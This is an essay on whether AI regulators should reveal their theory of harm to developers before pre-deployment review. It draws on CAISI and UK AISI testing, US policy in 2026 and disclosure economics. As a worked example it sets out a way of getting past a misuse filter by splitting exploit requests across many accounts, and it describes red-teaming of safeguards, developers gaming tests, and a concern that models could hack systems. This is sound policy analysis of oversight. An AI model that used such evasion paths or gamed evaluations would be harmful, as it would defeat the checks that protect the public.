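# Whether regulators should tell AI developers their working theory of harm before a pre-deployment review

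## What a working theory of harm is and where it enters a review

Pre-deployment review is government examination of an AI model before its release, whether the developer volunteers for it or a law requires it. Government specialists test some frontier models, which are those at or near the limit of what current systems can do, for dangerous abilities such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department's standards institute, does this kind of testing in the United States, and the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does it in Britain.

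By the time reviewers get access to a model, they usually have some idea of who might misuse it, what those people might do with it, and which protections they would have to get past. Should reviewers tell the developer this before testing starts, and if so, how much? Few people have written about this directly. Some of the evidence comes from AI reviews in 2025 and 2026, and much of it is analogy with longer-established regulators.

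### The phrase and its parts

"Theory of harm" is a term from competition law. An authority reviewing a merger has to explain how the deal could hurt customers. It might argue that two firms selling close substitutes now hold each other's prices down and would stop doing so under one owner. The authority's economists can then look for evidence for or against that mechanism. In AI, a working theory of harm is a reviewer's provisional account of who could cause what harm with a model, by which steps, and what evidence would confirm or refute it.

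In a merger case, the feared harm comes from the merging firms acting on ordinary commercial motives, whereas in a case of AI misuse it comes from a stranger who uses the product against the developer's wishes. The developer may want to prevent the harm as much as the reviewer does and still have a large financial stake in the result of the review.

AI safety researchers speak more often of threat models and risk scenarios than of theories of harm. A threat model, a term from computer security, describes the attackers a system has to withstand, what they want and which weak points they could use. A risk scenario describes one such attack as a sequence of events. Both overlap heavily with a theory of harm, and a reviewer may well build the theory from a general threat model. But a theory of harm concerns one model and one planned release, and it includes a statement of what would prove it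 wrong. The review should clearly strengthen or weaken that theory, while a general threat model, such as one for AI-assisted ransomware, can stay in use for years.

Suppose a developer has built a model that can read a program's code, find flaws that the program's makers missed, and write code that uses those flaws to break in. Such a model is plausible. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* credits Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with finding thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers in April 2026. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, cite a UK AISI test in which Mythos could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network with some reliability, work that would take people 20 hours.

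The developer of the hypothetical model plans to offer it to the general public with three safeguards, or measures that keep people from misusing it. The developer has trained the model to refuse requests for attack code. A filter scans each conversation and blocks those that look like an attack. Account checks limit fuller access to security professionals the developer has vetted.

In the reviewer's theory, the actor is a ransomware gang that knows how to run an extortion scheme but has nobody who can write new exploits. The capability it would get from the model is turning an unknown flaw into working attack code. The path is that gang members open a dozen accounts, split the job into pieces that each look like routine debugging, and combine the answers on their own machines. The safeguard that fails is the filter, which checks each conversation separately and so misses an attack spread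 over many. The harm is that a group of rural hospitals loses its patient records and appointment systems for two weeks.

The theory fails if the model, tested with its safeguards off, cannot write a working exploit for unfamiliar software. It also fails if the developer's staff link the dozen accounts and close them before the gang has all the pieces. It is much weaker if free tools already do the job as well, because the release would then add little. The harm depends on every step, so disproving any one of them refutes the theory. That would not rule out harm by other paths, such as a gang stealing a vetted professional's login, for which the reviewer would need a separate theory.

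### Five levels of disclosure

A reviewer can reveal five things about this theory, each more or less independently of the others.

| Level of disclosure | What the developer would hear in the example |
|---|---|
| Risk area | The review concerns cyber misuse. |
| Path to harm | A gang could split an attack over many accounts, and the filter reads conversations one at a time. |
| Threshold for action | If testers get working exploits for three of ten unfamiliar programs with the safeguards on, the reviewer will advise against general release. |
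| Test items | The ten programs, the flaws in them and the prompts that the testers will use. |
| Interim findings | After a week, testers have working exploits for two of the ten programs. |

"Should they share it?" has no single answer because the developer can do different things with each of these.

Regulators would find it hard to keep the risk area secret and have little reason to try. A company that has built a flaw-finding model knows what a government will worry about, and CAISI's main subjects are already public. *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, from Tom's Hardware, lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Naming the area at least lets the developer put the right staff on the call.

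Most of the disagreement is about whether to disclose the path. A developer who is told the path might reply that its fraud team already compares accounts, which the reviewer couldn't have known. Or its engineers might spend the next week training the filter to catch this one trick but not similar ones. If a written description of the path leaked, it would also be useful to a ransomware gang.

Fairness is a reason to disclose the threshold. People who have to meet a standard ordinarily expect to know what it is, and a developer that knows the threshold can plan its release around it. But the developer can also adjust the model until testers get exploits for two programs instead of three. If the change doesn't make the model safer, the developer is gaming the test, which means improving the result without a matching improvement in the safety the test should measure.

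The case for secrecy is much stronger for the test items. In a held-out test, the developer has not seen the items and cannot prepare for them individually. A developer that had the ten programs could train the model to refuse on those ten, and even an honest developer could accidentally include them in its training data. Either way, the score would no longer indicate how the model handles other programs.

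A developer will normally learn the results of a review eventually, so sharing interim findings mostly changes when it learns them. Sharing them early lets its engineers start fixing problems or point out that the testers have set the model up wrongly. It also encourages the developer to start negotiating before the reviewer has finished.

Revealing one level can partly reveal another. A finding that names the program involved reveals a test item, and a threshold stated in exploits per ten programs gives a fair idea of the test. A reviewer who means to reveal only one level has to check what else a clever reader could infer from it.

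### Who holds the facts

What the reviewer gains by talking to the developer depends on who has the missing information. Model facts are facts about a particular model and its safeguards, such as what it can do and how the developer trained it.

At the start of a review, only the developer knows some of the relevant facts, such as what code the training data contained, what its own red team (staff who attack the model to find weaknesses) found, and whether anyone compares suspicious accounts. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, warns that companies joining the new US scheme might face more probing questions about model architecture, training data and red-teaming results.

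A tester with enough access and time can independently discover other facts about the model, such as how often it produces a working exploit, how often it refuses, and whether rewording a request gets around the refusal. Some facts are still unknown to both sides, including how the model will perform once users connect it to tools that do not exist at the time of the review, and what skills it has that no test has yet revealed.

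The terms of access affect what a reviewer can test and what it must ask the developer. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. A tester with such a version can measure the hypothetical model's raw ability to write exploits without relying on the developer's word. But the reviewer has to ask how the developer's fraud team works, because testing any version of the model won't show that. It is difficult to ask a precise question about linked accounts without revealing the reason for asking.

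One fact of this kind can greatly change the reviewer's estimate, as an example with invented numbers shows. Say the theory has four links: the gang tries it, the model is capable enough, the split requests get past the safeguards, and the attack on the hospitals' networks succeeds. The reviewer gives each link a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, so the whole chain has a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. Now the developer explains that its staff compare accounts daily, and the reviewer cuts the third link to 10%, which lowers the total to about 3%. This short conversation saves weeks of misdirected testing if the explanation is true, but leads the reviewer to drop a sound concern if it is false or exaggerated. The reviewer therefore needs a way to check the answer as well as a reason to ask for it.

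A government may also know things from its intelligence services that the developer may not, such as which gangs are active and what they lack. In the example, the reviewer probably knows more about the actor and the harm, and the developer probably knows more about the capability and the safeguards.

### The steps of a review

A review begins with the developer telling the government that a model is coming and roughly when. The two sides then agree which version the testers will get, for how long and under what confidentiality terms. After testing, the reviewers write up their findings. Finally, someone decides whether to release the model, delay it, restrict it or fix it first. In a voluntary system, the developer makes this decision.

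The theory of harm matters from the second step on. A reviewer worried about the model's underlying capabilities should ask for a version without safeguards, while one worried that the filter may fail needs the version customers will get, with the filter running. An attentive developer can guess part of the theory from the request alone. During testing, the theory determines which tasks the testers run first, which matters when time is short. In the findings, the theory becomes a claim with evidence, and by then the developer will usually learn at least its outline. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether to disclose the theory between notice and the end of testing.

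### The US arrangements in late 2026

CAISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover evaluation before release, assessment afterward and related research. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements, which Tom's Hardware identified as the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST reported that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The agreements allow testing in classified environments, and evaluators from other parts of government may take part. NIST said the agreements support information-sharing and voluntary product improvements, but did not specify what evaluators tell a developer before an evaluation begins.

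Four weeks later, on 2 June 2026, President Trump opened a second channel by signing Executive Order 14409 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to build two things, in consultation with others.

One is a classified process for benchmarking the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA determines which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the head of CISA and other officials.

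The other is a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, under agreed protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. It can also work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure. The government's access would come before the planned release to those partners, which may be well before the public release. Tom's Hardware reported that an earlier draft had allowed 90 days. Under an express clause, the section can't be read to authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting of new models.

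These terms settle some of the five levels and leave others open. The risk area is public, since the order's model reviews cover only cyber capabilities. The threshold is secret, and Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts this with the public criteria of the EU AI Act. Agencies are to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", which leaves disclosure of the findings to officials' discretion. The order has no provision on the path to harm. The framework that the agencies wrote under it may have one, but the White House finalized the framework in August without releasing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

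A month before the order, Ball and Frazier proposed a similar but more open process. They wanted a voluntary two- or three-week test before general release, in which CAISI would use publicly disclosed evaluations tied to clearly established threat models. They worried that AI companies understand what their models can do weeks or months before the institutions that must defend against misuse can prepare. They also doubted that existing law lets a president compel such testing. If they are right, a reviewer in the US system depends on the developer's goodwill for any fact about the model that testing cannot reveal, and may have to be somewhat open about why it is asking a question to get an answer.

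Other commentators found weaknesses in the order itself. The Congressional Research Service noted that coverage would have gaps if major developers declined to take part, officials drew the criteria narrowly, or the review was too short to identify the risks. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objected that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no qualified outsider to catch errors. Liu proposed independent assessors from federally funded research centers. A developer that knew the reviewer's reasoning could also catch some errors, though it would have a motive to dispute correct findings as well.

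The third arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, relies on companies to check themselves. Trump signed the voluntary, one-page Accord on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) reports that each company agrees to run internal controls on its models, have an internal team make sure the controls work, bring in an independent external auditor and put a board committee in charge of oversight. The signatories only partly overlap with the five companies that have CAISI agreements. Microsoft has a CAISI agreement but did not sign the Accord, while Meta and Nvidia signed it but are not among the five.

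On 3 December 2026 members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies and set deadlines, CNA (2026) reported. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards, and it will aim to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

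The Accord contains the beginnings of a theory of harm very different from the ransomware one. Companies promise to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", in the text that The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces. The actor here is the model, so no gang has to split up requests, and account checks on customers would not help. To test for this harm, an auditor needs to know the path to harm and what evidence would refute the theory, just as a government reviewer does. The Accord's four layers leave the companies and the auditors they hire to work out both.

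By October, CAISI had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, relaying a report by The Information, described a plan for three of its senior officials to report to the White House's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. A month later, in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), two former officials gave a similar account of informal reporting to a White House office. The center then had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn asked what role government testing plays if companies set up their own evaluators. The Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force announced on 4 October, is due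 to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027.

### The two positions

One argument for sharing the theory is that the reviewer has little time. Under the order, the reviewer has at most 30 days and cannot compel anyone to answer questions. The developer could explain in an afternoon how its staff link suspicious accounts, which outside testers might not work out in 30 days. A reviewer who keeps the theory secret may spend that time investigating a weakness that does not exist, or may find a real one too late for anyone to fix it before release.

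The case for withholding the theory of harm is that an outside reviewer adds most by trying what the developer did not expect, since a developer can already test its own model against the dangers it has in mind. If the developer knows in advance how the regulator thinks harm could occur, a good result may show only that its engineers blocked that route in time for the review. The developer would also be the first to comment on the theory, and it stands to lose the most money if the theory is true.

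## How naming the concern changes what the reviewer can learn

Suppose the reviewer in the ransomware example asks the developer for everything relevant to cyber misuse and explains no further. The developer's staff might send their red-team results, a description of the filter and the rules on attack code. They might well leave out the work of the fraud team, which compares accounts to catch people paying with stolen cards. This would be an honest omission, because they think of the fraud team as dealing with payments. Its relevance to hospital ransomware is clear only to someone worried about a gang splitting its requests across a dozen accounts.

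The main argument for sharing the theory is that the developer otherwise has to guess what to look for. Which facts about the model are relevant depends on how the reviewer thinks the harm would happen.

A standard list of questions would reduce the guessing but could still miss the regulator's concern. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives sample lists of what developers could report to governments. Its cybersecurity list has 15 entries, including the training datasets, the results of penetration tests (authorized attempts to break in), evidence that the model can find and exploit flaws, and the way users get their credentials. None covers whether anyone compares accounts, so the developer could complete the list honestly and the reviewer would still believe that nothing links the gang's dozen accounts. Under the paper's scheme,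 officials who have read a report can ask the developer for more about its design decisions and internal processes.

Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, proposed that companies start reporting before they train a model. The reports would include the expected dates, computing power and capability level, a description of the data, and which outside bodies will test the model and for how long. A reviewer could use this information to plan a review and form a first theory of harm, but it is too general to show whether that theory is right.

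A reviewer who keeps the theory private can still ask pointed questions, such as whether anyone compares accounts, but only about premises the reviewer already doubts. The theory also contains premises that the reviewer takes for granted and so never asks about. For example, the reviewer may have read in the developer's documentation that the filter checks each conversation separately, when the developer changed this last month. Asking whether anyone compares accounts would not reveal the change, but an engineer who saw the whole path to harm written down would probably notice the mistake. This argument supports disclosing that path. It gives no reason to disclose the test items and little reason to disclose the threshold, since neither would help the developer find or correct a fact about the model.

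### When silence is evidence

Naming the concern also changes what the reviewer can infer from getting no answer. Benndorf, Kübler and Normann illustrate the idea with a prediction about car insurance. Careful drivers install a box that records how they drive, hoping for lower premiums. Insurers conclude that drivers without a box tend to be worse risks and charge them more. Eventually, people who refuse a box may be unable to get insurance.

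Economists call this process unraveling. *Disclosure under Unawareness* (Li and Schipper, 2017) gives a small example. A seller has one of four kinds of good, at $4 a unit. A buyer who knew the kind would buy one unit of the worst, two of the next, then three, and four of the best. The seller can prove the kind or stay vague, but cannot lie. A seller with the best kind proves it and sells four units. A buyer who gets no proof can therefore rule out the best kind, so a seller with the second-best kind has a reason to prove it too, to avoid being taken for something worse. The same reasoning applies to the next kind down. Only a seller with the worst kind gains nothing from proof, so the buyer can take a lack of proof as a sign of the worst kind.

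Li and Schipper modeled their game on Milgrom and Roberts (1986). *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* asks when a decision-maker can get all the relevant information from people with a stake in the decision. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition among the interested parties, usually thought necessary, may not be needed if the information is verifiable and the decision-maker reasons strategically, knows which variables matter and knows what the interested party wants. If the decision-maker is naive or poorly informed, even competition is generally not enough.

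In a pre-deployment review, the reviewer usually hears from one interested party, the developer, and knows that it wants to release the model. How much the reviewer can learn therefore depends heavily on whether it knows what to ask. The developer also has to know what the reviewer is asking about. Otherwise its silence has an innocent explanation, as in the case of the fraud team, and the reviewer can conclude very little from it.

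Suppose, for illustration, that half of all developers have a weak safeguard against split requests, so the reviewer starts with a probability of 0.5 that this developer's safeguard is weak. Developers with a weak safeguard have no proof to offer and stay silent. Of those with a sound one, 20% volunteer proof when the reviewer has not named the concern. Out of 100 developers, 10 send proof and 90 stay silent, 50 of whom have a weak safeguard. Silence therefore raises the probability only from 0.5 to 50/90, or about 0.56.

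Now the reviewer names the question, and 90% of the developers with a sound safeguard supply proof. That makes 45 who send it and 55 who do not. The same 50 weak developers are among the silent, so silence now raises the probability to 50/55, or 0.91. In general, if *d* is the share of sound developers who supply proof,

P(weak | silence) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − *d*)) = 1 / (2 − *d*).

Naming the concern lets the reviewer clear 45 developers instead of 10 and concentrate suspicion on the 55 who stay silent, without becoming more suspicious of developers as a group. Five of those 55 still have a sound safeguard, so silence should lead to a test of the safeguard rather than directly to an adverse finding.

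### Where the inference breaks down

The 20% and 90% are guesses, and the result depends heavily on them. If naming the question persuaded only half of the sound developers to supply proof, a developer's silence would raise the probability that its safeguards are weak to 0.67. The calculation also assumes that developers know whether their safeguards work, that those with sound ones can prove it easily, and that those with weak ones cannot fake the proof. The table shows the results, again out of 100 developers, when the reviewer names the question but some of these assumptions are false.

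| Situation after the reviewer names the question | Answer convincingly | Weak among them | Stay silent | Weak among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the assumptions hold | 45 | 0 | 55 | 50 (91%) |
| 20 of the 50 sound developers never tested the safeguard | 27 | 0 | 73 | 50 (68%) |
| 15 of the 50 weak developers give a convincing false answer | 60 | 15 (25%) | 40 | 35 (88%) |
| 45 of the 50 weak developers do so | 90 | 45 (50%) | 10 | 5 (50%) |

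When the technology is new, a developer's silence is likely to reflect ignorance. It may have a good safeguard but no record of anyone trying to beat it with a dozen accounts. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) credits Dye (1985) with the point that if the reviewer cannot tell whether a silent party has the information, a party hiding bad information can pass for one that has none. This is a reason to name the concern early, because a developer with three weeks' notice can run the missing test and supply the result.

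Some developers may prefer not to test for a concern that a regulator has named. Kolt and colleagues warn that a legal duty to disclose safety test results could deter rigorous testing, because the results might expose a company to liability. They suggest safe harbors, which legally protect companies that report in good faith. Without such protection, a developer's lawyers might see a named concern as a reason not to test for it.

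A developer may also have proof that it doesn't want to disclose. To show that its staff link suspicious accounts, the company might have to hand over customer records or explain fraud-detection methods that it guards closely. Some developers with sound safeguards would rather remain under suspicion. Developers may also be reluctant to reveal how old their evidence is. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* models a situation in which parties with recent observations pay to certify them, while those whose observations are old enough keep quiet. A developer might likewise have a good result from an early version of its AI system and prefer not to mention the date, so the reviewer should ask for it.

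Then the reviewer has to draw the right conclusion from silence, which people often fail to do. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment in which people disclosed private information when it was favorable and withheld it when it was not. Many recipients were not skeptical enough about undisclosed information unless they got repeated feedback. *Hiding a Flaw?* (Farina and Leccese, 2025) describes the same pattern in earlier experiments with a single relevant attribute. Professional reviewers may be warier than laboratory participants, but they see few frontier models and may wait a long time to find out what a silence concealed, so they have little chance to learn skepticism. A reviewer who treats silence as neutral keeps an estimate of 50% when the evidence supports 91%.

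A reviewer with few options may also learn nothing from a developer's silence. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) covers decision-makers who choose among a few actions and so cannot respond to every small change in their beliefs. Say the reviewer can recommend only release or delay, starts with a 50% estimate that a safeguard is weak, and recommends delay if that estimate rises above 60%. If every developer stays silent, silence carries no information, so the estimate stays at 50% and the reviewer recommends release. Developers with sound safeguards then have no reason to go to the trouble of proving it, and developers with weak ones get the same recommendation. The reviewer could prevent this by announcing that an unanswered question will count against release, though the announcement would have limited force in a voluntary system like the American one.

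### When the reviewer cannot check the answer

False answers do the most to limit what the reviewer can learn. In the last row of the table, developers with weak safeguards are as likely to give a convincing assurance as those with sound ones, so the reviewer learns nothing from either an answer or a silence. Naming the concern can make this worse, because a developer with a weak safeguard then knows exactly which reassurance would satisfy the reviewer.

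Most real answers fall between proof and bare assertion. The developer can show that its staff compare accounts every day. It is harder to show that the comparison would catch a careful gang whose members use different payment cards and log in from different countries. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) notes that the standard result fails when information is only partly verifiable, meaning some parties have no message to distinguish them from everyone else. A developer with an excellent fraud team may be in that position if a mediocre team would produce the same paperwork.

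The reviewer can often find a way to check a developer's assertion. Most directly, the reviewer can open a dozen accounts, split a task among them and see whether anyone closes them, although a developer that expects this test can prepare for it. Belfield suggests comparing facts that should fit together. The length of a training run, the computing power, the amount of data and the expected capability should be roughly in proportion, and if they are not, officials have grounds for further questions. The same method would work for safeguards. If a developer claims that two people investigate 5,000 suspicious accounts a day, the reviewer should ask how they get through that many.

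Developers need to report their own test results in enough detail for someone else to judge them. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what assessments of frontier models increasingly need to disclose: the system tested, the tools it could use, the methods for drawing out its abilities, the resources available and the checks on the results. OpenAI had outside evaluators in mind, but a reviewer could ask for the same details when a developer cites an internal test. Kolt and colleagues also suggest penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, and independent auditors to help detect it. Both would require a stronger legal basis than the voluntary US arrangements provide.

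Answers that the reviewer can check may still mislead, because the developer chooses which ones to give. Suppose its red team ran ten trial attacks using several accounts, and staff closed the accounts in time in seven of them. The developer sends genuine records of those seven only. A reviewer who knows that there were ten trials will assume that the other three went badly, but one who doesn't know will see a perfect score. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) identifies this as a common reason why full disclosure fails in theory, since the amount of evidence is uncertain and the party holding it cannot prove that there is no more. An honest developer that ran only seven trials would also struggle to show that there was no eighth. It helps if the reviewer asks how many trials were run, and when, before asking how they went.

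A developer answering a general request also makes this selection, and it chooses the subject as well, though critics of sharing could say that a named concern makes selection easier because the developer knows which records to pick from. *Strategic Argumentation* gives the example of a patient who does not know which factors should decide a treatment and relies on a doctor who may profit from one of the options. The doctor can steer the choice without lying. A reviewer who lets the developer decide what is relevant is in much the same position as the patient.

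### Government testing at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025

The closest AI evidence comes from 2025, when CAISI and UK AISI tested systems from OpenAI and Anthropic. When the American institute signed its agreements with the two companies in 2024, NIST said the institute planned to give them feedback on possible safety improvements. Both companies described the testing on 12 September 2025, and their accounts show what this feedback involved in practice.

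According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), in May UK AISI began attacking the company's safeguards against biological misuse, including those in GPT-5 and in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for the user. OpenAI gave the testers unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, model versions with some guardrails removed, and its internal policy guidance on biological misuse. The testers could also read the reasoning that OpenAI's monitoring models wrote while checking for violations. During testing, OpenAI switched off some of its protections, including account bans, so the testers could examine one part at a time.

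The work went in rounds, with UK AISI attacking a prototype, OpenAI strengthening it, and UK AISI attacking again. The teams met roughly once a week until the two products were released in July and August, and OpenAI built special test configurations in response to what the testers found. UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led to engineering fixes, others to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies or to further training of the classifiers that flag forbidden content. OpenAI did not say how long these repairs took. It reported UK AISI's view that the full set of safeguards had become substantially stronger, and that by the end a successful general attack required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings during development.

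CAISI examined the security of ChatGPT Agent. Early access helped its team understand how the product worked, but they attacked the version OpenAI had already released. The team found two previously unknown flaws that, in some circumstances, could have let a sophisticated attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI fixed both within one business day of hearing about them.

CAISI at first judged these flaws useless to an attacker because other protections in the product seemed to block them. After further analysis, the team found a way around those protections that worked about half the time. If CAISI had described its concern to OpenAI before then, an engineer might honestly have replied that the other protections addressed it. That correction would have been checkable up to a point, but wrong. A reviewer who shares a theory of harm should therefore treat the developer's correction as a new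 claim to test.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes an even wider exchange. Both agencies tested several versions of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which catch attempts to get around a model's restrictions, on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before and after release. Anthropic supplied models at every level of protection, from none to full, along with the architecture of the safeguards, a record of known weaknesses, and detailed content rules. The testers could see the classifiers' scores and adjust their attacks accordingly. The two sides were in contact daily at critical points.

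Anthropic listed five kinds of finding but did not say how many findings there were in total or how long repairs took. In one case it restructured its safeguards to address a whole class of weakness instead of patching only the attack that had exposed it. The company wrote that its openness had helped the testers aim at valuable targets "rather than searching blindly for weaknesses".

Everyone who described this work had some interest in calling it a success. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* also says that in-depth access, including safeguard details and tools that are not public, benefited the institute's evaluations. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) cites "concrete security improvements". None of them compared the results with those of equally skilled testers who had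 less information. OpenAI also acknowledged that the access let UK AISI find some failures that would have been much harder for malicious users to find, so the number of reports overstates how many failures a real attacker would have found.

Still, judging by these accounts, the testers would probably have done worse working alone. They got facts that outside testing would not have revealed quickly, and the developers got findings in time to act on many of them.

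The accounts support exchanging information during testing, but they are not evidence for disclosing a theory of harm beforehand. The developers knew the general risk area, and OpenAI's own policies defined misuse for the biological work. But neither company described an agency setting out a path to harm before testing began. As far as anyone can tell from these accounts, the agencies could have achieved the same improvements while keeping their theories to themselves until the first vulnerability report. Once an agency filed such a report, the developer knew the part of the path it described.

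Anthropic said that the agencies had tested its assumptions and pointed out where its threat models might need more evidence. In that case the developer had shown its own theory of harm to the reviewers, and their criticism was useful. A developer's criticism of the reviewers' theory would plausibly be useful too, though the developer, unlike the agencies, would have a financial reason to find fault.

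### Facts outside the theory

If the reviewer names one concern, the developer may address only that concern, as a cautious company lawyer would advise. For example, a developer asked about split accounts might describe its fraud team but not mention that thieves have recently been stealing the logins of vetted security professionals. Its response would be true and fully answer the question, but the reviewer would miss the more serious problem.

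Even a skeptical reviewer cannot infer anything from this silence, because the stolen logins never came up. Li and Schipper's game shows how much such silence can hurt a buyer. In one version, the buyer knows about the good's quality but has never thought about a further feature, which makes low-quality goods less useful. A seller of the worst kind doesn't mention the feature. The buyer then purchases two units instead of one, which raises the seller's income from $4 to $8 and lowers the buyer's payoff from 14 to 8. When Li and Schipper tried this with real players, full disclosure was less common if the buyer was unaware of the feature, but the difference was only marginally significant, and they wrote that the question needed further work.

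Keeping the theory secret would not solve this problem, because the developer in the example would have had no more reason to volunteer the stolen logins if the request had been vague. But disclosing the whole theory does add a risk, because it lets the developer see what the reviewer has not thought of.

Milgrom and Roberts found that a decision-maker needs less prior knowledge when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, presumably because one party will raise what another would rather leave out. A pre-deployment review has no such opposing party, because neither the hospitals that would suffer from the attack nor rival developers take part.

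Someone who accepts the case for sharing might therefore want the reviewer to ask open questions before describing its concern. The reviewer could ask what surprised the red team, what the company would test if it had another month, and which kind of misuse of the previous model was hardest to stop. An engineer might answer the last question by bringing up the stolen logins. After hearing a detailed account of a ransomware gang with a dozen accounts, the same engineer may well discuss only that.

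This is a good reply, but it concerns when to share the theory more than whether to share it. A reviewer who asks only open questions can draw only a weak inference from silence, at 56%. But in this calculation, a reviewer who asks open questions first and then names the concern learns as much as one who names it at the start. The 10 developers who would have volunteered proof do so in the first conversation, 35 more supply it in the second, and the same 55 remain silent.

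Asking in this order also makes some unverified answers more credible. Suppose that before the reviewer names the concern, 10 of the 50 sound developers say they compare accounts, and 1 of the 50 weak ones falsely says the same. A developer who makes the claim then has a 1 in 11 chance of having a weak safeguard. After the reviewer names the concern, 45 sound developers and 15 weak ones make the claim, as in the third row of the table, and the chance rises to 1 in 4. The reviewer can use this difference only if they write down the early answers before revealing the path.

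Open questions take up time in a short review, and a wary company that has guessed the concern from the access request may answer them with a prepared statement. Developers also cannot report a skill they have not noticed in the model, whether the question is open or pointed, so testers need some time to explore without a theory.

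## What followed when reasons were withheld: the 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government restricted Anthropic's two newest models and, by the company's account, gave no specific details of the danger. The models were already on sale, so the case is mainly relevant to the drawbacks of an unexplained decision and only indirectly to what reviewers should tell a developer before a review. But it shows how a developer behaves when it has to guess the government's theory of harm.

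Most of the dates are firm, but accounts of the motives come largely from unnamed officials and company insiders. Hoefer (2026) warned in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent by Blocking Mythos?* that nearly all the early information was second-hand, and that much of it came from people with a stake in how the public understood the episode.

### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, a program that lets selected organizations use the model for cyber defense. Fable 5 was the public version, with much tighter limits on cyber work.

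Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company worked with the US government, UK AISI and private testers to attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch, and that nobody found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden tasks. Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes a source close to the company as saying that Anthropic had notified the government of the release date several times and heard no objection. In *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report published by Dawn, a person close to the company went further and said that the government had approved the release.

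Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, then found a way round some of Fable's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else, and the officials encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios reported that at least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning.

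Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", and gave no further details. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license before any foreign national could use either model, even one living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

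Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department the following Monday. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, allowing a list of trusted organizations to use Mythos 5. The exemption covered those organizations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, but it did not cover Fable 5, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes. Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day, after 18 days offline according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

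### What Lutnick told Anthropic

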